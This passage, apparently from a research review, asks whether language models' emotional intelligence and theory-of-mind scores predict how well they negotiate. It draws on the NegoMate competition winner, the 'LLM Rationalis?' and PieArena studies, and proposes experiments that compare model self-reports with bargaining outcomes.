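The success of NegoMate, the competition's overall winner, suggests that using this ability may matter more than having it. Its prompt made the model analyse its own goals and the counterpart's likely priorities before making any offers. It ranked in the top 1% for value created, the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for the counterpart's impression. The other agents ran on the same model and presumably had the same ability. Some models in Gu and colleagues' study could also identify what a character knew but used this information only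 after a reminder. NegoMate's result is only suggestive, because its prompt contained many other elements, including protection against leaking its strategy.

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models tended to fix on extreme offers, whatever their bargaining position, and that more capable models did not bargain better. Scores on emotional intelligence tests generally rise with a model's overall ability, so they are unlikely to predict bargaining skill if that skill does not rise too. But four models are too few to establish this, and newer models may behave differently.

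*PieArena* ranks models by what they earn when they negotiate against copies of themselves, other models and people in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Its abstract lists theory of mind among the skills that negotiation requires, but does not mention a comparison with separate tests of that skill. Researchers could give the ranked models an emotional intelligence test and a theory of mind test, then check whether either predicts earnings after controlling for general ability.

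These experiments also lack self-reports from models without a persona. In the jersey dispute, only the people described themselves, and Kwon and colleagues name emotional intelligence among the traits that future work might add. A researcher could ask each model about specific habits, such as whether it looks for a trade before lowering its price, and then have it bargain in separate conversations against the same set of counterparts. She would need to record deals, value created, value claimed and the counterpart's impression separately. In the competition, warmth raised an agent's average earnings but lowered what it earned per deal, so whether a self-rating looked useful could depend on which measure she chose.
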